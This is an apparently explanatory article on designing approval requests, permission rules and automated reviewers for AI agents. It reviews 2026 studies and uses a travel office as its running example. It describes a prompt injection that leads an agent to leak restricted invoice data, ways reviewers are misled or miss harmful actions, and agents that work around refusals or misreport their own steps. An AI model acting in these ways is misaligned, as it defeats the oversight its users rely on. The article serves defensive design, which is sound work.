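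I wouldn't read every approval as a failure. One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people who approved every action agreed to it. Many of them were presumably glad of the help. A better sign of trouble is that some people contradicted answers they had given about similar actions before the day began. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a request for that kind of action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it.

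The study was also short, with no real money or data at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The gap between that group and the per-action approval group was slightly larger in the original sample, at 25.0 points, but that sample had only 16 people with their own rules.

Broad rules also have a technical weakness, because they depend on correctly identifying which tools "delete" or "spend". Yan built a classifier that did this from the tools' descriptions and tested it on 120 human-labeled tools. In a simulation, "never" rules based on its output missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. These errors didn't affect the 113 participants, because Yan had sorted their 18 actions by hand.

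### Tying "always allow" to a resource

Users might find it easier to approve or refuse narrow categories than four broad ones. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that lets users limit what "always allow" covers. In many products, clicking "always allow" for a file-search tool permanently lets it search anywhere. ConLeash instead offers choices such as "this file" or "this folder". If the user picks the sales folder, later searches there run without an approval request, but a search of the whole home directory triggers a new request.

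ConLeash sits between the application and its MCP servers. A language model describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the call changes. Ordinary code then compares this description with the permissions the user has given. Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to other people. ConLeash turns these into refusals that no later approval can override. It also tracks sensitive data from step to step, so compressing a secret file doesn't make it acceptable to send.

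Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the buttons. Each participant also wrote a prohibition in each of three further tasks, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 correctly. The other three were too vague, like "don't touch my photos".

A study this small can show that people use a bounded permission when they see one, and it can reveal problems like the photo rule. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and a 95% interval for that share starts at about 70%, so a majority preference is credible among people like them. But Li and colleagues recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and one of the researchers moderated each session by video. The 48 prohibitions all came from three prepared tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often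 an office's own rules would fail. A boundary's protection also depends on how people answer the agent's next request, and Yan's rule-writers approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 tool calls went beyond what the user had allowed earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of these calls, while permissions for a whole tool caught none. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, caught 6. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers identified the 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. They acknowledge that auto mode is meant to catch dangerous actions instead. ConLeash was also slow in testing. Its language model took 4.69 seconds to describe a call, though reusing saved descriptions would shorten this.

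### Writing rules that settle cases in advance

For the travel office, I'd suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect past cases of one kind of action, such as 30 cancellations of duplicate bookings, and note what the staff decided. Add some awkward invented ones, including two relatives who share a phone number.
2. Find the fact that decided each case. Yan suggests looking at the recipient, the amount, the purpose and the type of data.
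3. Write the refusals first. If nobody can think of a case they would approve, the rule is "never".
4. Write permissions that name the resource, the largest amount and an end date.
5. Before writing "ask", name something the person will know at the time of the request that nobody knows now. If there is no such thing, make the decision now.
6. Move each refusal as far up the table of limits as possible. If the agent must never delete customers, take that right away from its database account and don't rely on a rule in the harness.
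7. Run the collected cases through the rules and count how many still end in "ask". Then attempt the forbidden actions in the test environment, both with the agent's tools and from the shell.

Yan also proposes letting the system suggest rules. If Lena keeps approving emails to the same hotel, the interface could offer to allow that address while still asking about new ones.

For duplicate bookings, the result might look like this:

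| Action | Refuse if | Allow if | Ask if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge two customer records | The dates of birth differ | Full name and date of birth match, and the office has saved both records | A date of birth is missing |
| Cancel a duplicate seat | It is the customer's only seat on the tour | The same customer has two seats, and the agent has checked that the booking is for one person | The booking doesn't give the number of travellers |
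| Refund a cancelled seat | Total refunds would exceed the price paid | The money goes back to the original card | The original card has expired |
| Email the customer | The message contains passport data | It uses the standard text and the address in the booking | The text differs from the standard one |

The agent must make a request for anything that matches no entry. Emails are still irreversible, but the office has now authorised one narrow kind in advance. A job with two genuine duplicates, which used to produce six requests, can now run without any. The Novaks' records stay separate because their dates of birth differ. The same rule will also prevent the agent from merging genuine duplicates if a clerk once mistyped a date of birth, and Lena will have to merge those herself.

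## What an approval request should show

The rules for duplicate bookings still leave some cases to Lena, such as merging two records when one has no date of birth. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined also ask a person for approval.

To answer an approval request well, Lena needs to know what she originally allowed, since she may have written the instruction an hour ago. She also needs to know exactly what the agent will do, including the customer, booking and amount, and which earlier steps matter to the decision, such as the agent matching two people by their phone number. Finally, she needs to know whether the office can undo the action if her answer is wrong.

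### Five ways to present an action

| Form | What the person can see | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw command | The exact text the software will run | The effects, including those of any script the command starts |
| Plain description | The purpose, in ordinary words | Whatever the agent misunderstood or left out |
| Difference view | Old and new values side by side | Effects outside the compared data, and why the agent chose this record |
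| Draft | The message as the recipient will read it | Whether its claims are true, and where an attachment came from |
| Whole plan | The goal and the order of the steps | Facts the agent has yet to discover, and errors in carrying out the plan |

A raw command is precise, but the person asked to approve it may not know what it will do, as with the "python3 setup.py" request in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected.

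Plain descriptions are easier to read, but they can repeat their writer's mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant wanted garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The participant believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. An approval request should therefore take names, amounts and recipients from the booking system or the tool call itself, not from the agent's summary.

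For files and records, a difference view is usually better, but nobody knows what a complicated command will change until it runs. One solution is to run the command first and hold back the result. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user has seen which files it added, modified, deleted or renamed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, which does this for one command at a time. Caper saves the agent's working environment, runs the command there, and reports its effects to the approver. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise, it restores the saved one. Rollback cannot recall data that has left the machine, so Caper blocks outgoing network access during the run and reports any attempt to connect.

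An email has no old version to compare with, so the person approving it has to see the draft. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends a preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. Participants who wanted no interruptions during a file search still wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. But a draft can read well and still be wrong, and an approver who didn't know that Anna Novak has a son would see no problem with "We have removed your duplicate booking."

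Whole plans have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people's involvement helped repair imperfect plans, but that their trust didn't fall enough when a plan was poor, partly because the text looked plausible. A plan helps people spot a missing or unwanted step, but Lena can't sensibly approve "refund the duplicates" before the agent has found out who they are.

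### When every step is permitted

All five forms can leave out the fact that decides the case if it lies several steps back. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, illustrate this with invoices. A user wants an agent to match up invoices from suppliers and email the result to an outside auditor, with the restriction "summary totals only". The run then goes as follows:

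1. The agent reads the invoices and a note from a vendor. The note contains instructions planted by an attacker.
2. Following them, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
3. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The email would send the data the user had excluded, even though the user has permitted the email tool and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a person can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. The same cumulative violation could happen without an attacker if the agent included the rows because it expected an auditor to want details.

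Their proposed interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), follows four principles:

1. Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
2. Show the actual tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
3. Put the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement.
4. Link that statement to the recorded events behind it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

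In the invoice case, the interface shows "summary totals only" at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the email would send it to the auditor. The user still has to decide whether that breaks the restriction.

The statement comes from a monitor, a separate program that records the agent's tool calls and never relies on the agent's account. The monitor also tracks where each file's content came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the fourth inherits the history of all three, even if the agent copied nothing from two of them. This rule can raise false suspicions, but it preserves the history of sensitive data when the agent puts that data in a new file.

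The monitor gives each proposed action one of three verdicts. The verdict is "unknown" if the monitor's record of the relevant data is incomplete, so missing evidence never counts as permission. Otherwise, the verdict is "violation" if the combined effect breaks the user's restrictions and "allowed" if it doesn't. The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone, and in the researchers' tests it blocked both violations and unknowns.

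### The study of 80 people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each participant answered 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
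| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the CCL contained the same facts, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of better organisation. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the CCL. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the CCL, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The CCL may well be better than a log, but 20 people per interface are too few to be sure. The evidence that it is faster is slightly stronger,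 with a saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0.

The third interface added both the user's original restriction and the log, so the study can't show how much the restriction would have achieved alone. An office could still start by showing the restriction, because quoting one sentence takes far less work than tracking the history of every file.

Unsafe requests were also much more common in the study than they should be in a travel office. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people answered at the same rates, replacing the short description with the CCL would stop about three more unsafe actions and about 58 more harmless ones. The second figure comes from a difference of only seven decisions, and people may behave differently when errors are rare. Still, the estimate shows why an office should reserve a detailed request for actions where a wrong approval would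 do far more harm than a wrong refusal.

The CCL gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to trace a file back through two earlier files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

The study also didn't include any false statements from the monitor. In another experiment, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people checked an agent's answers with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. They were checking finished answers rather than approving actions, but a neat summary could also make a wrong approval feel safer.

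### How reliable the monitor was

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without participants. They had two small language models perform office tasks in simulated runs, half of which contained an attack. Without blocking, the two agents caused forbidden effects in 52 and 58 of their 120 attack runs each. Blocking reduced those counts to 6 and 7, but each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

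In a further test, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 prepared violations, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 cumulative violations, it recognised 69 when it tracked where data came from and 48 when it didn't. It recognised only 30 when it didn't have the user's restrictions to compare against, and false alarms tripled. Generic warnings about "sensitive actions" are therefore a poor substitute for the user's own words.

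These results depend on the monitor seeing everything. When the researchers removed part of its record, it recognised 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Such gaps are likely in an office where colleagues edit the same bookings by hand. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing, which seems better than blocking them all.

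The monitor wouldn't have saved Adam Novak's booking. Lena told the agent to remove duplicates and set no restriction that the merge would break, so the monitor would have allowed the merge even with a complete record of the agent's steps. An approval request has to show facts about the target for a reviewer to notice that it's the wrong one.

### What people look at in practice

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look mainly at one part of the request, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% the command or title. These groups overlap, and people may overstate how careful they are. Designers should put the fact the user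 most needs for the decision in the title, because it may be the only part the user reads.

People also judge whether a request fits the task, and 67.3% are less likely to approve an action that doesn't. Clear limits make 81.3% more likely to approve access, and 76.6% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A request that shows the original instruction and the exact scope helps people make checks that many already attempt.

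Interviewees also considered whether they could reverse an action, and one relied on backups and version history when an agent requested permission to delete files. Salerno and colleagues propose, but did not test, requests that show whether a rollback is possible and how it would work, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult. An unreliable "can be undone" label could make people careless, so here too the office should try the restoration before using the label.

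Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to refuse either one action or the whole approach, instead of having only a single "deny" button. They base this on an interviewee who refused several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking but carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals.

### Rewriting a request

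Suppose Adam's record has no date of birth, so the office's rule about merges can't settle the case. A typical request would look like this:

> **Merge duplicate customer?**
>
> merge_customers(keep=18852, remove=20417)
>
> Allow / Always allow / Deny

The title calls the customer a duplicate, which is what Lena is being asked to decide. The numbers mean nothing to her, and "always allow" would cover people she has never heard of. The request also leaves out the consequences of the merge. The office can reverse the merge itself, but it can't take back an email that could follow. Under the office's rules, one customer with two seats is a duplicate booking, so once the records are merged, the agent may cancel a seat, refund it and send the standard email without asking again.

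A better request would contain the following:

| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Title | Are Anna Novak and Adam Novak the same person? |
| Your instruction | "We booked some people twice on the Lisbon tour. Remove the duplicates, refund them and let them know." |
| Same in both records | Surname, phone number, tour |
| Different | First name |
| Missing | Adam's date of birth |
| If you answer yes | The agent will merge the records, cancel Adam's seat, refund €480 to the card that paid for it and email Anna. [Read the email] |
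| Can we undo this? | Merge: yes, from saved copies. Seat: only until someone else buys it. Refund: only with the customer's agreement. Email: no. |
| Your approval covers | These four steps, once, until 17:00 today |
| Choices | Same person, go ahead / Different people, keep both bookings / Not sure, change nothing |

In this version, Lena answers a question about something she may know or can find out with a phone call, instead of judging a command. The names and the missing date come directly from the database. If she answers "Different people", the agent may not merge the records or otherwise treat them as duplicates, for example by cancelling Adam's seat. Nobody has tested this particular request, so the office should try it on staff with a mix of real duplicates and relatives.

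### Tying the approval to the action

A good request protects the Novaks only if the agent then does what the request described. If Lena approves a refund for one booking and the agent changes the booking number before sending the command, she hasn't approved the new refund. The harness has to store the exact tool and inputs she saw and compare them with the call the agent makes. If anything differs, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again.

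The approval should also lapse if the facts behind it change. A colleague might fill in Adam's date of birth or move him to another tour while the request waits for an answer. Just before acting, the harness should reread the displayed values and cancel the approval if any have changed. It should also allow only one attempt per approval. If the refund times out, the agent has to check whether the money went through before anyone authorises another payment.

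*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, proposes tying each approval to the person, agent, session, tool, inputs, scope and expiry time, but finds that an unchanged command can still do more than the person expected. The booking system's automatic cancellation email would be an example. Caper avoids part of this problem by running the command first and then showing the approver its effects. Approval keeps that result, so the command doesn't have to run again under different conditions.

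The request also has to be accurate about when the agent will ask and how long a permission lasts. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found problems with both. They set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but someone relying on that setting would expect a request. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a permission to delete files remained active in an old task after the user started a new one, contrary to the wording of the request. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke the permission permanently within the app.

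## How often people should be asked, and when software should review instead

An accurate approval request doesn't protect anyone if the person clicks "Allow" without reading it. Each harmless request makes this more likely, an effect known as approval fatigue. Browser security warnings and cookie banners encourage the same habit.

Instead of asking a person, a system can use an automated reviewer, a separate model or program that allows or blocks each proposed action. To compare the two, a designer needs each one's detection rate (the share of harmful proposed actions it blocks) and the share of harmless actions it blocks by mistake.

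### How people respond to too many requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most are probably harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the actions it checks, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue.

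Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, which is plausible. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets users tell the agent what to change. Many rejections may therefore be ordinary revisions, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of mistakes that users catch.

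People's efforts to avoid requests are better evidence of fatigue. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. (It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules.) Also, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

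OpenAI saw the same habit in its internal traffic, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Without automated review, many users would realistically have no review at all.

### How two automated reviewers work

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automated reviewer. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on three of its plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A proposed action goes through up to five steps:

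1. Claude Code applies fixed rules, with refusals and specific "ask" rules first as usual. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Narrow permissions still count, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run anything in Python.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a second model called the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
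3. If the quick check flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, the second check cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction not to work around it. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user.
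5. After three consecutive blocks, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface, it ends the run instead.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision, or the tools' output, where an attacker may have planted instructions. Without this information, it often can't tell where a target came from.

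In the Novaks' case, a reviewer of this kind would receive Lena's instruction to remove duplicates and a command to merge customers 18852 and 20417. It might block the merge because Lena never named those customers. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name. But the reviewer would receive the same kind of information for a merge of two genuine duplicates, so it would have no basis for allowing one and blocking the other.

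OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an equivalent called Auto-review, which relies more heavily on a sandbox. Actions that the sandbox permits run without review, and the reviewer checks only those that need to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

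By the same figures, the reviewer never saw 93% of the actions, so safety depended heavily on how the sandbox was set up. If it had contained a live customer database, the agent could have wrongly deleted data there without any check.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the Codex reviewer also reads relevant tool outputs and can look up missing facts, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. For example, it could compare the first names in the two Novak records. But this also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

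### The study of 1,053 testers

For a controlled comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

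The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

In the bottom row, auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers caught only six of them. Showing a person the commands that the software has already allowed is therefore a weak second check.

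Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline but not why the rate was low to begin with. Asking people less often may be necessary, but it won't by itself make them good at reading shell commands.

The sample is large enough that chance can't explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%. The more serious doubts concern what the study measured:

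- Anthropic makes the product and designed the comparison. The commands were clearly dangerous, which is the kind of action auto mode exists to block. Anthropic gives no rate of false blocks for this study, though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.
- The testers weren't protecting their own work. Someone paid to complete a task in a disposable environment has less reason to read a command than a developer whose database is at risk.
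- Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, and this could account for part of the fall.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this analysis. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

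These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each did serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally harmful. Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some return to manual approval for work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. Auto mode may be safer, but this comparison can't show that it caused the difference.

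### Why people did better in Yan's study

In Yan's study of 113 people, those asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the assistant's overreach, more than four times the detection rate of Anthropic's testers. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Yan's participants had less time to tire because they answered only 18 requests, but fatigue can't fully explain the difference, since Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start. The frequency of bad requests may matter more. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. Someone who has just refused an unwanted lounge pass is likely to look harder at the next request.

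The actions also differed. Most people can say whether they want an assistant to read their private messages, but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and attention to detail. Yan's participants were also deciding what they would want for themselves, while Anthropic's testers were protecting an environment they had no stake in.

The automated arms of the two studies can't be compared, because people made every refusal in Yan's study. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, but the two results are consistent if people are better at judging a few decisions about their own wishes than at finding one bad command among dozens of routine ones.

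### What automated reviewers miss

An automated reviewer's results vary enormously with the material. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately vague instructions. The user's aim was clear, but the instruction left open which resources the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The table sets their results beside the vendors' own:

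| Test | Material | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, August study | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, engineering post | 52 real cases of an agent going too far, and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | 253 changes made under vague instructions | 81.0% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
| Trębacz and colleagues (Codex) | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far, and real internal requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% |

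The 17% figure comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user may ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

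With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a run of 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block, assuming errors are independent. A false block is tolerable when the agent can complete the task another way, but less so when the blocked action is the task itself, such as refunding a customer.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. More than a third of the changes in their test were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions among the 160 it did review. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The test is still relevant to the travel office because "remove the duplicates" is vague in the same way as the test's instructions.

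A command can also cause harm that its text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* presents 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With Anthropic's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without any approval. The tests ran auto mode with a substitute classifier model and another company's agent, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

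Their own reviewer had the same difficulty when it was given only the conversation and the command, blocking 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it was also given what the command had done in a trial run, it blocked 1.0% of them and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Anthropic also reports progress from giving its classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. After such changes, the miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. For the travel office, giving the reviewer both customer records may matter more than choosing a better model.

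The prompt injection results are weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, even though they look the best. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation of this result. Even without a reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The effect of review was easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

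Auto mode may also remove a chance to catch misunderstandings. According to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Asking what "duplicates" meant could have saved Adam's booking before there was any command to review.

### Choosing who reviews an action

The studies suggest giving people a small number of decisions that depend on what they know, and leaving frequent technical checks to software. For each kind of action, the office can work through these questions in order:

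1. Can a limit or a standing rule settle the case? If so, use it and ask nobody.
2. If the action goes wrong, will someone notice in time, and has the office tested the restoration? If both are true, let the action run without review and log it.
3. Does the right answer depend on something only a person knows or can find out, or would a mistake do serious harm that nobody can undo? If so, ask a person.
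4. Otherwise, use an automated reviewer and let it pass a case to a person when it lacks the facts to decide.

In the travel office, this gives:

| Action | Who reviews it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the mailbox | Nobody | Nothing changes |
| Merge records with the same full name and date of birth | Nobody | The rule settles it, and the office has saved both records |
| Visit a website after reading customer data | Automated reviewer | The request could leak data, and there may be dozens |
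| Run a script the agent has written on a copy of the database | Automated reviewer | Lena can't judge the code, and the copy limits the damage |
| Merge records when a date of birth is missing | Lena | She can phone the customer |
| Send a customer a non-standard email | Lena | Nobody can recall it, and she can judge the wording |

Giving people the gravest decisions can make sense even though testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Instead of checking code, Lena gets a rare question about two customers, with the relevant facts in front of her. She will still make mistakes, so the limits on the agent's access have to stay in place, and an automated reviewer can check her cases first for errors that are visible in the tool call.

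Some auto mode users already divide the work in a similar way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these examples show what satisfied users do, not how well it works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

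A rule in the software should determine which actions a person reviews and which the software reviews. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for a specific command always triggers a request for approval, even in auto mode. Writing "don't push until I review" in the conversation is less reliable because a long session can lose the instruction, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns.

No study has established a safe number of requests per day. The office can estimate its own detection rate by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally sending staff a fake request that does nothing if approved. Staff should know that these tests happen. If they miss too many, the office should improve the real requests and have rules or software handle the routine ones, because telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

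### What to show when software decides

Users need to know which actions ran under a rule, which ones software approved and which ones a person approved. Otherwise they may assume a person checked an email when nobody did.

When an action is blocked, the interface should show the exact action, the reason and what the agent did next. Claude Code's notice names the tool but, in most sessions, gives only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason. Its list of recent denials describes a shell command in the agent's own words, so the user has to find the call in the conversation to see the actual command.

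The interface should also distinguish a refusal from a technical failure. If the reviewer times out, the action may still be safe, and OpenAI tells the agent this. A person who wants to overrule a refusal should be able to allow that exact action once. Codex allows this, although its reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

A list of blocks contains only the mistakes the reviewer caught. The ones it missed are among the actions it allowed, so the interface should draw attention to those that are hard to undo. For Lena, the display might look like this:

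| Part | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Who decided | 63 actions ran under your rules. Software approved 41 and blocked 1. You approved 2. |
| Blocked | Refund of €480 for Adam Novak's seat on the Lisbon tour |
| Reason | The instruction doesn't name Adam, and his first name differs from Anna's |
| What happened next | The agent left his booking unchanged and continued with the other customers |
| Choices | Allow this refund once / Keep it blocked / Stop the run |
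| Allowed and hard to undo | One refund and one email. [Check them] |

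## Where to place reviews in a long task

An approval request covers one proposed action. In a long task, the user may also need to check the work so far, and review points are the moments when the agent asks for this. Suppose Lena asks the agent to remove duplicate bookings from all forty of next summer's tours. Checking after every step would be almost as much work as doing the job herself, but if she checks only at the end, the agent may have repeated a wrong decision from the first tour on the other thirty-nine.

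Checking every step is expensive even when software does it. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes tests in which a coding agent proposed five candidates for each step and an automated verifier chose one. The agent solved 76.0% of the tasks, up from 75.5% without the verifier. It also needed fewer steps, but the total cost was 2.32 times as high.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates where reviews should go between these extremes, based on a small study of how people repair an agent's mistakes.

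### How people find and repair an error

Eight participants each used existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check, but one said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

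Most participants dealt with errors in the same order:

1. Confirm: the user compares the final screen with the result they expected.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, the user goes back and inspects the steps from the beginning until they find the first error.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction. Exceptions to the pattern included two people who knew the cooking game Overcooked well and jumped straight to the moments they suspected, and participants in two invoice trials who fixed the spreadsheet themselves because the errors were minor.

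The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it took. In one trip-planning run, the log listed a click on 4 July as the start date, while the screenshot showed 9 July. A review point, like an approval request, therefore has to show the actual state of the booking or file.

### The scheduling model

Zhou and colleagues turn this sequence into a formula for the expected time a task takes. Each step has a success probability *p*, which is the chance that the agent gets it right if everything before it was right. Once a step goes wrong, the model treats every later step as wrong too. There are four time costs:

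- *c*, to confirm the result at a review
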